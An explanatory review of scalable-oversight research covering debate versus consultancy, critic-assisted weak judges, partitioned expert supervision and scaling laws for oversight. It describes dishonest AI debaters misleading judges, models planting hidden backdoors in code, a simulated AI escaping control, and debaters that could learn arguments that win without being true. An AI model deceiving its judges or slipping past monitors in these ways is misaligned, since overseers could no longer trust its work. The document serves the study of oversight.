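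The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 25. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote it. Confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered scores so much that judges averaged −1.24 in consultancies, less than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50–50 at the start.

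When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate no longer beat consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% where it defended the right one. It also kept repeating the same quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They used GPT-4 Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and had a model pick the one a judge would find most convincing. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts in the final test. The table compares the two studies.

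| Who argued | Who judged | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (New York) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (New York) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | A language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguing models were, measuring persuasiveness by how often a judge sided with a model, which does not require knowing the right answer. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

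The New York researchers had predicted this pattern. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, their honest debater had missed useful evidence that a more skilled debater might find. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. Their comparison between people and GPT-4 is weak evidence for the trend because they ran the different kinds of session in different months with different participants. Khan and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested many debaters on the same task.

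Human judges in the second study also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. When the researchers kept only the debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could send the other questions to an expert. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because a judge can use questions to direct a debate towards whatever is still unclear.

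All of these debates depended on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right. The debaters therefore helped partly by finding passages that the judge could have understood without help. A language model was right 92.5% of the time when it read the whole story and 76% of the time when it judged a debate. For a superhuman system's work, there may be no text that would let the judge do equally well alone.

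### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. No people took part in the debates, which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued and four language models, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged.

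Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When judges couldn't see the article, debate also beat having them answer alone, except with the weakest judge. Judges who read the article did better still.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate was small or absent. On the text questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did better without debate. Neither extra rounds of debate nor choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made a significant difference. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

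Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer questions directly and give them little practice at judging debates, so training the judges might help. They also warn that consultancy is easy to beat, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

They therefore compared versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defends the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. The judge usually believed the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. The invented acceptance rates below show why this tradeoff could be worthwhile even if overall accuracy stays the same.

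| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant chooses its answer | 95% | 85% | 82% |
| Debater chooses its answer | 88% | 50% | 82% |

If acceptance gives a reward of 1, a right answer gets 0.10 more on average than a wrong one under consultancy, and 0.38 more under debate. RL learns from that difference, so the debate judge would provide a much better training signal.

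### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this use of debate with newer models. A *proposer* writes a solution and argues for it, and a *critic*, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison case, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no participant has to argue for something it thinks is false. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. Programs could check the solutions to both, but the judge had to decide without these checks.

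The researchers measured the judges by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can make a useless judge look good. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who approves all of them is 80% accurate. Another judge approves 72 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes it 82% accurate. For each of the two classes, right and wrong solutions, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

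where $TP$ is the number of solutions the judge correctly put in the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly put there and $FN$ the number it wrongly left out. The first judge scores 0.89 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, and macro-F1 is the average, 0.44. The second judge scores 0.89 and 0.53, so its macro-F1 is 0.71.

The next table shows how much the critic improved macro-F1. The last column, based on a review of transcripts, gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself instead of summarising what it had read.

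| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
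| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right ones as before. Replacing the critic with a second proposer did not have the same effect on the programming problems.

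Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers also say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

The judges that benefited from the critic's help ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have got about the same accuracy by using the critic's verdict alone. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but these critics had no incentive to deceive. The researchers advise developers to compare critic and judge before relying on this method, but that comparison requires correct answers, which developers don't have for the work that most needs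 oversight.

The critic's first statement produced all of the benefit. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. In the theory of debate, longer exchanges let a judge settle harder questions because each round narrows the dispute until the judge has to check only one small claim. The experiment did not test that process, because its judges read a whole transcript and gave a verdict on the whole solution.

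A single critique takes less work than a debate, and earlier evidence suggests that critiques help people as well as models. Elasky et al. cite two studies, Saunders et al. (2022) and McAleese et al. (2024), in which model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and in code written by models. The critiques also included problems that did not exist. Saunders et al. found that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were harder to criticise. Oversight therefore depends on whether models get better at criticising answers faster than their answers get harder to criticise.

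### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can judge an answer because it draws on several fields. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

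Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is the one in that field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. Let $\hat{q}$ be the share of the "no" cases in which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The system's estimated accuracy is

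$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

Suppose a system answers questions with four options and avoids the excluded option 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. On average, a third of its wrong answers fall on the excluded option, so if 10% of its answers fall there, about 30% are wrong.

Because each exclusion carries less information than a correct answer, researchers need $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many exclusions to get an equally precise estimate, where $A$ is the true accuracy. They need about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 12.4 times as many with ten options. Mistakes also have a larger effect. If 2% of the exclusions ruled out the right answer, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 66%.

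The researchers tested the method on medical and financial questions, among others, and used the estimates to improve systems of AI agents. The method reduces how much any one person needs to know, but somebody must first list the possible answers, including the right one. An open-ended research plan has no such list, and its worst flaw may lie in a field whose experts nobody thought to consult.

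### How the gap affects oversight

Most of these experiments compare a few pairs of models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. It treats oversight as a game between the overseer, called the Guard, and a system that tries to get past it, called Houdini. Each model has one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini. As in chess, the difference between the two players' ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning.

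The researchers then plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They expect skill at any one game to be flat at first, rise with general ability and then level off. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one has much greater general ability.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* also studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard (the overseer) has a 400-point Elo advantage over a Houdini (the model it oversees) of the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either role. If the Houdini is 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and direct oversight works 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each step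 has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two evenly spaced models in between, each step has an 82% chance, but all three succeed only 56% of the time.

The table gives the estimates for four games, assuming the best number of steps and a final system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | How the Guard wins | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer | 51.7% |
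| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A hidden fault fails to work, or a reviewer finds it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A simulated AI system fails to escape | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games means little, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins those games. At this gap, debate improves on guessing by an estimated 1.7 percentage points.

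The trends within each game are more informative. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers much more than it helped reviewers, though mainly because the faults they planted worked more often, not because they hid them better.

The estimates for nested oversight extrapolate from straight lines fitted to the models' ratings, and they assume that a failure at one step does not make failure at the next more likely. A flaw passed from each model to its successor would break that assumption. The models were also following instructions to play a villain, so the figures can't be read as the chance of controlling a real system.

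### Persuasive systems

GPT-4 was bad at deception in 2023, but the New York researchers thought it plausible that AI systems would soon argue and persuade well enough to make debate an important part of their training.

More persuasive systems would be a serious problem for consultancy and ordinary human ratings, where a single system makes its case. People who argued for wrong answers fooled judges 40% of the time, and a better persuader would presumably fool them more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also found that RLHF could make a model's wrong answers more convincing. But nobody argued the other side in their experiments, so they did not test what happens when an equally persuasive opponent replies.

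More skilled debaters make the judge more accurate only if the added skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. If the honest debater starts out 100 Elo points more convincing, the judge is right 64% of the time. That accuracy stays the same if both debaters gain 200 points. It rises to 76% if the honest one gains 300 and the dishonest one 200, and falls to 50%, the same as guessing, if the gains are reversed.

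Khan and colleagues found that the honest side's advantage grew with skill. Kenton and colleagues also found that it was easier to argue for the truth, but did not find that this advantage clearly grew with skill. In the New York debates, rhetoric or style swayed the judge in only 8% of the mistakes, while a dishonest debater exploited the judge's mistaken intuition in 29%. A more persuasive system might be better at finding such intuitions, and hearing both sides does not help if the honest debater can't overcome them.

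None of these studies trained debaters on the judge's verdicts, which Irving and colleagues had proposed. Khan and colleagues came closest by choosing the best of 16 arguments, which moves a policy only slightly, by a KL divergence of about 1.8. RL can move it much further, and the accuracy gains might then continue, or they might reverse once the policy finds arguments that win without being true, as happened with the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. Kenton and colleagues cite promising early results from training debaters with RL, but those also used reading questions with a hidden text.

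### Use by AI companies

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that no leading AI company has a documented production use of scalable oversight protocols. Companies keep many details of their training private, so some may use these protocols without disclosing it. The studies of debate and critiques are all research experiments, which is consistent with the paper's statement.

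The statement also depends on what counts as such a protocol. Elasky and colleagues note that developers already use ratings from people, language models or both to train models on work that programs can't check. DeepSeek's proof grader works with a second model that checks whether the reported faults are real, an arrangement that partly resembles a proposer and a critic. These are all forms of AI help with judging, but none is a debate before a weaker judge.

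AI companies also use AI systems to review other AI systems' work. *Comprehension Audits* cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also cites a post in which an OpenAI researcher known online as roon wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of a model to read another's output, though people still read the code one or two model generations ago. The paper argues that AI could produce too much work for people to oversee long before that work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

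Judges in the experiments read every argument, yet Elasky and colleagues found that some checked less after a critic had spoken. A busy engineer has more reason to trust the summary without checking it. As a safeguard, *Comprehension Audits* proposes that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, work on that piece would stop until they can. The audits would show whether people understand the work they approve, but those people could still miss a flaw that nobody on the team knows how to recognise.
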